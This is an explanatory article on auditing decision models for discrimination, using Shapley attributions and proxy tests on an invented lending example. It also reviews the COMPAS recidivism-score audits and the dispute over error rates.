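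*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same pattern to criticize asymmetric values. The attributions jump when the auditor declares that one variable causes the other, even if the causal link has zero strength. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) traces such results to interactions, where two variables together are more informative than the sum of their separate contributions. The later variable gets all the extra credit. In one of the paper's examples, two variables play identical roles, but the second receives three times as much credit as the first. The paper also proves that asymmetric values behave better for models that add up separate effects.

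Asymmetric and causal values can also differ when two variables share a hidden cause. Suppose the parents' birthplace influences both an applicant's group and the district where the applicant lives, but group and district do not affect each other. Neither should come first in the causal order, so asymmetric values still give group −0.15. The causal values of Heskes and colleagues would give it zero, because changing someone's group would not move them to another district. The software described in *shapr* (2025) can compute both kinds of value, but the user has to supply the causal order and, for causal values, identify which sets of variables share a hidden cause. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information would negate the benefit of their method.

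Choosing an order also handles duplicates less completely than Kumar and colleagues suggest. They argue that a duplicate placed after the variable it copies gets zero and leaves the other attributions unchanged. Postcode does get zero if it must follow district, but group still gets −0.10 instead of −0.15, because it comes first in only one of the three remaining orders. To keep group at −0.15, the auditor would have to put postcode after group as well, or merge postcode with district.

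### Which differences to treat as justified

Putting district before group reduces group's attribution to zero, so redlining would pass the test. By choosing this order, the auditor accepts that the lender may treat the districts differently. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about mortgage lending studies that control for the borrower's neighborhood. It uses the legal scholar Ian Ayres's term "included-variable bias" for the error of adjusting for a variable that is itself part of the problem.

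Ayres illustrates this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Comparing only people with the same education would have made the racial gap look smaller, even though the employees were challenging the education requirement itself.

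In the extreme case, the bias can hide open discrimination, as with the lender that approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. If the auditor first learns an applicant's language, which reveals their group, then learning the group adds no information about the lender's decision. But leaving out everything correlated with a protected variable is not a solution either, because, as Jung and colleagues note, a zip code can act as a proxy for race and also provide legitimate information.

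Kilbertus and colleagues describe a skeptical viewpoint, in which every route from the protected characteristic to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, and a benevolent one, in which a route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. In practice, the choice between them determines who has to provide the evidence. A skeptical auditor would put district after group until the lender showed why district matters, while a benevolent auditor would put it before group until somebody showed that it was a proxy.

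The law can determine part of this choice. Grabowicz and colleagues explain that a business necessity clause lets a firm use an attribute associated with a protected variable if the attribute is relevant to the decision. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) divides a disparity into three parts: a direct effect of the protected characteristic, an indirect effect through variables it influences, such as education, and a spurious effect through shared causes. Somebody still has to decide which of these parts a business may rely on. According to *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), allowing none of them leads toward equal approval rates, while allowing the indirect and spurious parts leads toward predictive parity, under which the same score means the same chance of the outcome in every group.

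#### Adjusting only for risk

Jung and colleagues propose controlling for a variable only to the extent that it predicts the outcome the decision-maker cares about. They combine all the recorded variables into one estimate of risk, then compare people with the same estimate. They applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. Controlling for almost everything recorded reduced this ratio to about 1.2, while controlling only for the estimated chance of carrying a weapon raised it to about 2. Some recorded variables, such as "furtive movements", were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly.

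An auditor can use estimated risk as an accompanying predictor. Suppose, as before, that 80% of northerners and 60% of southerners would repay the invented lender. Risk then reveals the district, so group adds nothing once risk is included. If 70% would repay in both districts, risk carries no information, and the influence of group is −0.30 whether it is added before or after risk. The lender makes the same decisions in both cases, but it can cite a difference in repayment only in the first.

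However, the auditor needs outcomes to estimate risk. Jung and colleagues knew whether someone had a weapon only if police had frisked that person, so they had to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics carried weapons at the same rate whether or not police frisked them. The invented lender has never lent to anyone in the south, so the auditor could not use its records to estimate risk there.

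Even a justified variable can produce too large a difference between groups. Plecko and Bareinboim imagine a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A model trained on those decisions hires everyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50%, so it hires every man and no women, and the gap grows from two points to 100. For the invented lender with repayment rates of 80% and 60%, expected repayment differs by 12 points between the groups, but approval differs by 60. An auditor who accepts district as relevant can still ask the lender to justify the cutoff.

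### Variables missing from the file

The opposite error is to leave out something that legitimately affects the decision and so attribute its effect to the protected variable. Jung and colleagues give the example of loan officers who consider payment history that is missing from the researcher's data. If payment history differs by race, the officers may appear to discriminate when they do not. A firm may also keep some of its model's inputs secret, as in the audit of COMPAS. If district were missing from the invented lender's file, group would look like an independent factor in the decision.

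Adding more variables cannot fully solve this, because the auditor never knows whether the list is complete. Jung and colleagues calculated how much an unrecorded yes-or-no variable could change their result. They let it be as common or as rare as they liked in each racial group, and let it up to triple the odds of a frisk and of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic pedestrians were still more likely to be frisked than white pedestrians with the same risk. To check whether the threefold limit was large enough, they deleted 20 variables from a simulated version of the data. The resulting range still contained the true disparity.

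Similar reasoning can help with interpreting an attribution. For the lender that decides by group, learning the group once the district is known lowers the estimate for a refused southerner by 0.20. A missing variable could fully explain that lender's decisions only if it separated the two groups perfectly within each district, and such a variable would probably be another proxy for group.

### A procedure for choosing the set

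Reporting a single set of predictors can hide how much the answer varies. In *Shapley values and fairness*, Giudici and Neelakantan studied 157,269 mortgage applications made in New York in 2017. Race accounted for 3% of the explanation of a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. When they split the data by loan size, race accounted for 1% for small loans and 91% for large ones. Race was an input here, and they trained a new forest on each half, so the three figures describe different models, but they still show how misleading a single overall figure could be.

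A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. **Fix the set in advance.** The auditor should write down the predictors, the reason for including each one and the definition of similarity before seeing any attributions. Otherwise, someone could keep adding measures of location until group's share looked small enough.
2. **Group redundant variables.** District and postcode should count as one predictor. A variable that duplicates group should be merged with group or left out, because placing it among the accompanying predictors can hide discrimination.
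3. **Report several defensible sets.** One set might contain only the protected variable, another might add the variables that the firm can justify, and another might use estimated risk. The auditor should explain what each set treats as acceptable.
4. **Give the first-order and last-order values beside the average.** These are the changes in the estimate when the auditor learns the protected variable before all the other predictors and after all of them.

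For the refused southerner in the original table, the report might look like this:

| Accompanying predictors | Group first | Group last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| District | −0.30 | 0 | −0.15 |
| District and local school language | −0.30 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Repayment risk, if equal in both districts | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The first-order value does not depend on the accompanying predictors, so it is a useful reference point. The last-order value measures what group adds after the auditor has accounted for the other predictors. The average usually lies between these two values, but not always, as in the evenly mixed city. A last-order value of zero means little if the accompanying predictors already identify the applicant.

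## A full audit of the COMPAS risk scores

Mase and colleagues applied cohort Shapley to COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk-scoring tool for criminal defendants. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed the tool. Its formula is secret, and race is not among its inputs. After an arrest, staff fill in a questionnaire with the defendant, and the software returns several scores from 1 to 10. One estimates the risk of committing another crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

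The data come from an investigation by the American news organization ProPublica. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains that reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to public arrest records. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Researchers have tested fairness methods on the published file ever since, and the audit is best read as a historical benchmark for such methods. COMPAS is still in use, for example at a jail in New Mexico. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* argues that such tools need continual revalidation because the people they assess change over time.

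### The defendants and the five predictors

The audit covers 5,278 defendants, of whom 3,175 are Black and 2,103 White. Race is as the sheriff's office recorded it. Mase and colleagues counted a score of 5 to 10 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They used five predictors:

| Predictor | Categories |
|---|---|
| Prior arrests | 0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10, more than 10 |
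| Age | Under 25, 25–45, over 45 |
| Current charge | Felony, misdemeanor |
| Sex | Male, female |
| Race | Black, White |

Mase and colleagues treated defendants in the same category as similar and, with only five predictors, could calculate the attributions exactly.

The categories allow at most 120 combinations, or about 44 defendants per combination on average. Defendants with the same combination belong to the same cohorts, so they get the same attributions. A defendant's five attributions therefore add up to the high-risk rate for the defendant's combination minus the overall rate. They do not explain why one defendant scored 4 and another with the same combination scored 6.

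### Race and the high-risk label

The attribution to race was positive for every Black defendant, averaging +0.067, and negative for every White defendant, averaging −0.101. The White average is further from zero because there are fewer White defendants and the two averages must cancel when weighted by group size.

The 2023 paper replaces the 2021 one, but only the 2021 paper prints the average attributions for all five predictors. Here they are for the high-risk label, as Mase and colleagues reported them, with the difference between the groups and the totals added:

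| Predictor | Black | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.067 | −0.101 | 0.168 |
| Prior arrests | +0.016 | −0.024 | 0.040 |
| Age | +0.012 | −0.018 | 0.030 |
| Current charge | +0.003 | −0.004 | 0.007 |
| Sex | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | +0.098 | −0.148 | 0.246 |

Each total is the rate at which a group was rated medium or high risk, minus the overall rate. COMPAS therefore rated Black defendants medium or high risk about 25 percentage points more often than White defendants, and race accounts for 16.8 of those points, or 68% of the gap.

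Race adds about 0.149 on average when the auditor already knows at least one other variable. This follows because race comes first in one-fifth of the orders, where it adds the full 0.246, and the average over all orders is 0.168. So prior arrests, age, charge and sex, at least in these categories, leave much of the gap unexplained.

### Why this does not show that COMPAS used race

The public data lack several of the score's inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, compared the data with the developer's documentation. The general risk score draws on 12 questionnaire items about work and education and ten about substance abuse, all missing from the data. One question on the form asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage.

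The number of missing inputs is in dispute. Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS as based on 137 variables. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different paper, equivant objects to that figure and says that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. But even a few missing inputs could produce the result.

Suppose a score rated everyone without a steady job high risk, and no one else, and that 60% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants had no steady job. If the file did not record jobs, and the other four predictors were unrelated to jobs and race, the audit would attribute the whole 25-point gap to race, even though the score would contain no information about race beyond what jobs reveal.

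The wide age categories could have a similar effect. Rudin and colleagues report a median age at assessment of 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White defendants, both in the 25–45 category. An auditor who knows only the category can still learn something about age from race, and COMPAS depends heavily on age. Some of the 0.168 may therefore be the influence of age, which the file records too coarsely.

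### Race and the score's mistakes

Mase and colleagues repeated the calculation for the actual outcome, the residual and the two kinds of error. A false positive here is a defendant with a medium or high score and no new arrest. The average attributions to race were:

| Quantity | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | +0.067 | −0.101 |
| New arrest | +0.032 | −0.048 |
| Residual | −0.036 | +0.054 |
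| False positive | +0.022 | −0.033 |
| False negative | −0.014 | +0.021 |

The residual figures come from the 2023 paper and the others from 2021, so the rows can be inconsistent by 0.001. Learning that a defendant is Black raises the expected label by 6.7 points but the expected rate of new arrests by only 3.2. Race therefore helps predict the score's errors as well as the score itself.

The audit used a cutoff to turn the ten-point score into a yes-or-no label, and a cutoff can turn a modest difference in risk into a large difference in labels, as in the hiring example earlier. Some of the residual attribution could therefore come from the cutoff alone, so it does not necessarily mean that the underlying score exaggerates the risk of Black defendants.

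The false-positive figures are based on mistakes among all defendants. When Mase and colleagues included only defendants with no new arrest, the disadvantage for Black defendants was larger, and the attributions for the two groups were clearly separate.

In the calculation for all defendants, the effects of race for Black and White defendants overlapped. For a few combinations of the other characteristics, race counted against White defendants or in favor of Black ones. Mase and colleagues give the example of defendants 469 and 486, a Black woman and a White woman who matched on everything else. Both were under 25, faced a felony charge and had four to six prior arrests. Probably few defendants share that combination, so the exception may be due to chance.

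#### Differences between men and women

For the high-risk label, the difference between Black and White defendants in the attribution to race is larger among men (0.184) than among women (0.110).

| Average attribution | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, for the high-risk label | +0.072 | +0.045 | −0.112 | −0.065 |
| Race, for the residual | −0.037 | −0.031 | +0.058 | +0.042 |
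| Sex, for the residual | +0.018 | −0.083 | +0.023 | −0.082 |

The bottom row contains the largest residual attributions in the table. Learning that a defendant is a woman changes the expected label by only −0.002 on average, but it lowers the expected rate of new arrests by 8.5 points. COMPAS therefore overestimated women's risk relative to men's. ProPublica found the same thing with a simpler comparison. Among defendants rated high risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

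An auditor who looked only at the predictions would have seen almost no influence of sex and might have stopped there. In this case, the near-zero attribution was a sign of a problem, because sex carried information about the outcome.

### How certain the attributions are

A different sample of defendants would have given somewhat different averages. To estimate how different, Mase and colleagues used the Bayesian bootstrap, a method that the statistician Donald Rubin published in 1981. It has three steps:

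1. Give each defendant a random weight, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.
2. Recalculate every cohort average with these weights, and then the attributions.
3. Repeat with new weights, 1,000 times in this audit, and look at how widely the attributions vary.

The ordinary bootstrap draws defendants at random with replacement, so it leaves some out of each new sample. The Bayesian bootstrap gives every defendant a nonzero weight, so the person under study stays in every cohort. This makes it possible to calculate an interval for one individual.

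For the residual, the average attribution to race was significantly below zero for Black defendants and significantly above zero for White defendants, both overall and among men and women separately. These averages draw on hundreds or thousands of people, but an individual's attribution can depend on much smaller cohorts, whose averages are less certain.

Mase and colleagues illustrated this with defendant 2999, the Black defendant with the most negative attribution to race for the residual. As they expected, the interval was wider than those for the group averages. It was probably still too favorable, because they chose this defendant for an extreme value and acknowledge that they did not adjust for that choice. The most extreme of 3,175 values is likely to be partly due to chance, and a new sample would probably give a less extreme value for the same combination of predictors.

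The method can also understate uncertainty in very small cohorts. If all five members of a cohort have the same label, reweighting cannot change their average, so the average looks certain when it isn't. The intervals cover only chance variation in who was sampled. Missing inputs, mistaken records and the choice of age categories could change the attributions by more than the intervals suggest.

### The dispute over error rates

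ProPublica had reached its own verdict in 2016 by comparing error rates, using a slightly larger file of 7,214 defendants of all races:

| Rate | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

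ProPublica stressed the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have a medium or high score, while White defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low score. Its reporters also fitted a regression that adjusted for prior crimes, later offenses, age and sex. They reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

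Northpointe (now equivant) preferred the last row of the table. Its *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the scores are equally accurate for Black and White defendants and that the right statistics show no racial bias. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica's investigation used faulty statistics and failed to show bias. According to ProPublica, which stood by its findings, Northpointe dismissed the error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

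Both sides could be right about their own numbers because the standards conflict. Under an error-rate standard, people who do not reoffend should face the same risk of a false alarm whatever their race. Under a calibration standard, the same score should mean the same chance of reoffending. Mase and colleagues cite a formula from Alexandra Chouldechova that connects them:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

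Here $p$ is the share of the group that reoffends, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. Suppose COMPAS had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups. Given the rearrest rates in the table, the FPR would have to be about 45% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants. An imperfect score cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR for both groups if their rearrest rates differ.

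An attribution does not avoid this conflict, because the auditor has to choose which quantity to explain. The false-positive attributions follow ProPublica's standard. An auditor who preferred the developer's standard could keep only the defendants with medium or high scores and explain their new arrests. With race as the only predictor, ProPublica's published counts would give race an attribution of about +0.01 for Black defendants and −0.03 for White defendants. Those figures would suggest that the label was slightly too harsh on White defendants, so the same method applied to the same score would seem to support the developer's side.

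### Can age and criminal history explain the gap?

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the formula. They plotted the raw score, from which COMPAS derives the 1-to-10 rating, against age. The lowest scores at each age formed a smooth curve, which they took to be the contribution of age for people with little or no criminal history. The curve was steeper for young people, although the documentation seemed to describe a straight line. They then subtracted the curve from the raw scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race.

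Adding race barely improved the predictions. With a random forest, the typical error was 0.533 without race and 0.524 with it, and three other methods gave similar results. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

This is closer to the last-order value of race than to the Shapley average, and it uses exact ages and more detailed criminal records, so it does not contradict the large attributions that Mase and colleagues found. However, a small gain in accuracy does not rule out a noticeable difference between groups. If race shifted the raw score by a fixed amount between two equally common groups, a shift of about 0.2 would produce the gain that the random forest showed. For someone under 33, being three or four years younger changes the score by as much on Rudin and colleagues' age curve.

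Rudin and colleagues also criticize ProPublica's regression for assuming a linear effect of age, but the published regression sorted defendants into three age groups, the same ones that Mase and colleagues later used. The criticism is still partly valid, because defendants within a broad group differ in age, and the coefficient for race can reflect those differences.

Rudin and colleagues' most persuasive evidence is a rule that uses only age, predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about ten points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate about ten points higher for White defendants, because the Black defendants were younger. Unequal error rates therefore don't show that a model uses race, or even a suspicious proxy for it. But the gaps for COMPAS were about twice as large, so age alone doesn't explain them. Rudin and colleagues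 suggest that age and criminal history together might explain them, but stress that nobody outside the company can check their reconstruction.

Another reanalysis, *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), found that race had almost no influence on the COMPAS score but did influence its errors. The result for errors agrees with the cohort audit, but the result for the score seems to contradict it. This may be partly a matter of scale, because an index based on a share of variance can be small even when the groups' rates are far apart. For example, a 25-point gap between the groups accounts for only about 6% of the variance of a yes-or-no label.

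### Doubts about the data

The two-year file contains too many people who reoffended. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have had a full two years of follow-up. The file left out those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. Removing them lowers the rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates hardly change. Among people with medium or high scores, the share who reoffended falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for White defendants.

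The sample that Mase and colleagues started from probably has the same fault, since 2,809 of its 6,172 members, or 45.5%, had a new arrest. We can estimate what this does to the residual from Barenstein's counts for the larger file:

| Average residual | Black | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | −0.07 | +0.05 | 0.12 |
| Corrected file | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

The difference between the groups remains after the correction, so the attributions to race should be about the same. Mase and colleagues write that White defendants tended to reoffend more than predicted, but in the corrected file White defendants reoffended slightly less than predicted, and Black defendants much less. The +0.054 for White defendants is relative to the average defendant, so it is not evidence that COMPAS underestimated their risk.

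Other problems are harder to correct. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. New arrests are an imperfect measure of new crimes, because they also depend on policing. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarizes objections by Bao and coauthors, who warn of bias in the outcome, in the recorded race and in variables such as criminal history. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the audit will understate how much the score overestimates their risk, because the outcome will contain some of the same bias. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that the file does not clearly show who was in jail before trial, and reports advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods.

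Mase and colleagues accept much of this. They call the data "likely inadequate" for judging the true merits of COMPAS and say they chose the data because other researchers know it well. They also decline to say whether COMPAS is fair. In the 2021 paper, they explain that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of the effects, and that experts in criminal justice would have to decide which defendants, outcomes and predictors to study. They also had no data on judges' decisions, so they could not say whether COMPAS was more or less fair than the judges who used it.

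### A later causal analysis

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, used the same source for a causal analysis. They divided the racial gap into a direct effect of race on the score, an indirect effect through variables such as prior arrests, and a spurious effect from causes that race and the score share. They compared Black defendants with everyone else and counted only scores above 5 as high.

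Their method infers a causal diagram from the data and some assumptions, then calculates the range of effects compatible with it. For race, the direct and indirect effects were both zero. The spurious effect was between 23 and 28 percentage points.

Most of the causal conclusion in these results comes from the diagram. It contained no causal path from race to the score, so the first two effects had to be zero and the whole gap had to be spurious. The data supplied the size of the raw gap, which was 25 points, in the middle of the range.

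Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect can still be unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score. If the shared cause is where people live, the algorithm may be inferring defendants' neighborhoods and penalizing Black defendants through them, as in redlining. They caution that a different method of inferring the diagram could produce a slightly different one. They also describe a plausible alternative in which a judge's racial bias adds to a defendant's criminal record. If the diagram included that path, some of the 25 points could move from the spurious effect to the indirect one.

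## Checking the result with other methods

Part of the disagreement over COMPAS arose because each team measured something different. An auditor who attributes part of an output to race may find that another method gives a larger or smaller figure, or zero. Trying the methods on the invented lender helps show why.

### Removing group from the inputs

If race influences a model through other inputs, erasing every trace of race from those inputs should change what the model does. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, test this without retraining the model. Their procedure has five steps:

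1. Take one of the model's inputs and find its distribution within each group.
2. Work out a compromise distribution. With two groups it lies halfway between them, so if the median income is $40,000 in one group and $60,000 in the other, the compromise median is $50,000.
3. Change people's values as little as possible until every group has the compromise distribution. The input then reveals nothing about group.
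4. Do the same for every other input.
5. Run the original model on the altered records and measure how much accuracy it loses.

For the invented lender, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, so the compromise is 50%. The auditor changes the recorded district of 15 northerners in group A and 15 southerners in group B. The lender's rule then gives all 30 people the opposite decision.

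The loss of accuracy is much smaller. If 80% of northerners and 60% of southerners would repay, the lender's decisions correctly predict repayment for 60 of the 100 applicants before the change and 54 after it. If 70% would repay in both districts, the decisions are right for 50 applicants before and after, so the loss is zero. Measuring the loss of accuracy can therefore miss redlining when the lender's rule predicts repayment poorly.

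Adler and colleagues also offer a version that avoids this problem. It treats the model's original outputs as the correct answers and measures the share that change, which is 30% here. They introduced it because the accuracy results were noisy for a German credit dataset of 1,000 people. It also suits lenders because it does not require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid.

To test the procedure, Adler and colleagues generated 6,000 records in two equal classes. Input A was the record's number, B was twice that number and C was its negative. A fourth input was random and a fifth was constant. A decision tree trained on these records used only A and classified every test record correctly. Obscuring A reduced the tree's accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. Obscuring B or C reduced it to 53%, although the tree used neither. An earlier method by Henelius and coauthors, which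 scrambles inputs without adjusting the others, showed no effect for B or C.

Obscuring the random input also reduced accuracy, to 96%. Adler and colleagues explain that a random number identifies each record and so carries some information about the other inputs. A loss of a few percentage points is therefore weak evidence of an input's influence.

On US census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, obscuring sex changed 13% of a decision tree's predictions and obscuring race changed 8%. Scrambling either variable directly changed almost none of the predictions.

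The number of changed decisions does not depend on which other predictors the audit includes, as an attribution does. Adding a postcode that duplicates district shrinks group's attribution from −0.15 to −0.10, but obscuring group still reverses 30 decisions, because the lender still uses only district. The procedure is therefore a good check on an audit whose long list of predictors might have diluted the measured influence of race.

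The procedure's main weakness is that it alters one input at a time, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that some influence may remain. In the evenly mixed city from the earlier example, northern schools teach in group A's language and southern schools in group B's. If a lender approves northerners who speak the local school language and southerners who do not, it approves exactly the members of group A. But neither an applicant's district nor whether they speak the local school language reveals anything about group by itself. The procedure therefore leaves both inputs alone and finds no influence, while Cohort Shapley gives group an attribution of −0.33 for every refused applicant.

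### Tracing the influence to particular inputs

An auditor who finds that race matters in a model with many inputs will want to know which inputs carry the information about race. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) proposes replacing each person's value of one input with a random draw from other people and measuring how much the model's error increases. The auditor then repeats this, drawing only from people in the same racial group. If the error increases less the second time, part of the input's importance came from its link with race.

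In symbols, the importance of input $j$ relative to a set of variables $G$ is

$$\text{RFI}_j^G=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j^G,X_R))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(X_j,X_R))\bigr],$$

where $L$ is the error, $Y$ is the outcome, $X_R$ contains the other inputs and $\tilde X_j^G$ is a value drawn from people who share the person's values on $G$. The variables in $G$ need not be inputs to the model.

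Suppose the auditor counts changed decisions as errors. Drawing an applicant's district from all 100 applicants changes the decision 50% of the time. Drawing it from the applicant's own group changes the decision only 32% of the time, because most people in the same group live in the same district. The importance of district therefore falls by 18 percentage points, which is 36% of its original value.

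The auditor has to look at this drop rather than the importance of group, because König and colleagues prove that a variable the model does not use always has zero importance, whatever $G$ contains.

In one simulation by König and colleagues, a variable $X_1$ affects the outcome by two routes, one through $X_2$ and then $X_3$, and the other through $X_4$. A linear model trained on all four variables relied almost entirely on $X_3$ and $X_4$. Each of these became less important when the researchers drew its values from records with the same $X_1$. They then treated $X_2$ as an acceptable reason for differences, like the choice of department in the Berkeley example, and included it in $G$ before adding $X_1$. Adding $X_1$ no longer affected the importance of $X_3$, but it further reduced the importance of $X_4$. So $X_4$ carried some influence of $X_1$ that $X_2$ did not justify.

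A second simulation omitted a variable $C$ from the training data. The model gave one input a weight of 0.67, but that input's importance disappeared once $G$ included $C$. The input had no effect of its own and was only a proxy for $C$.

These simulations used simple linear relationships. Drawing realistic values is harder with real data, especially when there are many continuous variables. Replacing one input while leaving the others unchanged can also create unlikely combinations of values, and the model's errors on these combinations may make the replaced input seem important.

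### Finding a proxy inside the model

An auditor who can read the model's code can search it for a proxy directly. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, break a model into components, such as the individual tests in a decision tree. They look for a component that is both associated with the protected variable and influential. For a component $X$ and a protected variable $Z$, the association is

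$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the chance that the output changes when the component takes the value it has for another randomly chosen person. The auditor sets a threshold for each and examines the components that exceed both.

The invented lender's test of district has an association of 0.16 with group and an influence of 0.5. Whether it counts as a proxy depends on the thresholds set for these two values. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a proxy is acceptable, for example because of a business necessity.

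Their method can find a proxy even when the approval rates are equal. They describe a bank that uses zip codes to favor white applicants but hides this by also offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing. Suppose the invented lender approves northerners who are keen to borrow and southerners who are not, and that half the applicants of each group in each district are keen. Both groups then have a 50% approval rate, so learning an applicant's group first does not help the auditor predict the decision. But the lender's test of district still has an association of 0.16 with group and an influence of 0.5 on the decision.

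Cohort Shapley can also detect this if the file records how keen each applicant is. With district and keenness as the other predictors, it attributes −0.05 to group for a keen member of group B and +0.05 for one who is not keen. The simplest evidence is the approval rate among keen applicants, which is 80% in group A and 20% in group B, but the auditor would have to think of looking at keen applicants separately.

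#### Comparing the explanations

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes another test for biases that cancel out in the final decisions. The auditor computes Shapley values for the model's own inputs, then trains a second model to guess each person's group from these values. If the second model does better than chance, the inputs' contributions to the first model's output differ between groups. For the original lender, district has a Shapley value of +0.50 or −0.50, and guessing a person's group from this value is right 80% of the time.

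This test fails for the lender that also considers how keen applicants are. Under the interventional value function, district and keenness each receive +0.25 for every approved applicant and −0.25 for every refused one. Half the approved applicants and half the refused ones belong to group B, so the second model can't predict an applicant's group better than chance. The test works better when the inputs have separate effects that cancel, such as when one input favors group A and another favors group B.

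The nobias software package offers this test, and its documentation, *Fairness Audits*, presents it as a check for demographic parity. That is misleading, because a model can approve both groups at the same rate and still fail the test.

#### Experiments on proxy use

Datta and colleagues removed gender from the census income data and trained a decision tree. The tree's first test used "relationship", whose possible values include husband and wife, so the data still contained information about gender.

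The other results are less convincing. In data on 118 firefighters from the American legal case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the promotion rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with race, while its branches for the two ranks had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. In a Japanese credit dataset of 125 people, a test of joblessness had an association of 0.020 with gender, compared with 0.005 for the whole model. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

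The method's result also depends on how the program is written. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four requirements that each seem reasonable. They therefore define proxy use in terms of the code, so two programs that make identical decisions can get different results. Someone could rewrite a program to hide a proxy, or to spread the proxy over many components that each have little influence.

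### Regression with and without other factors

Auditors can check the result with a regression, which most already know how to run. Regressing the invented lender's decisions on group alone gives a coefficient of −0.60 for group B, which is the gap in approval rates. Adding location reduces the coefficient to zero, because location fully determines the decision. These coefficients correspond to the attributions from learning group first and learning it last, except that a coefficient compares group B with group A, while an attribution compares group B with the average. As with the order of learning, an auditor can use the zero to clear the lender only if location is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan.

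A related test examines the coefficient of the suspected proxy instead, as Colorado's draft insurance regulation would have done. Pope and Sydnor developed it in 2011 using data on employment. The auditor fits two regressions:

$$\hat y=\mu+\phi W+\gamma X+\text{error},\qquad \hat y=\mu'+\phi' W+\kappa A+\gamma' X+\text{error},$$

where $W$ is the suspected proxy, $A$ is the protected variable and $X$ contains the accepted factors. If the coefficient of $W$ changes when $A$ enters, then $W$ was absorbing part of the effect of $A$. The size of the shift is

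$$\phi-\phi'=\kappa\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in $A$ that goes with a one-unit difference in $W$ among people with the same $X$.

For the clerks' old interest rates, adding group reduces the coefficient of district from 1.2 percentage points to zero. The clerks charged group B 2 percentage points more, and the share of group B is 0.6 higher in the south, so the formula gives the same shift, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

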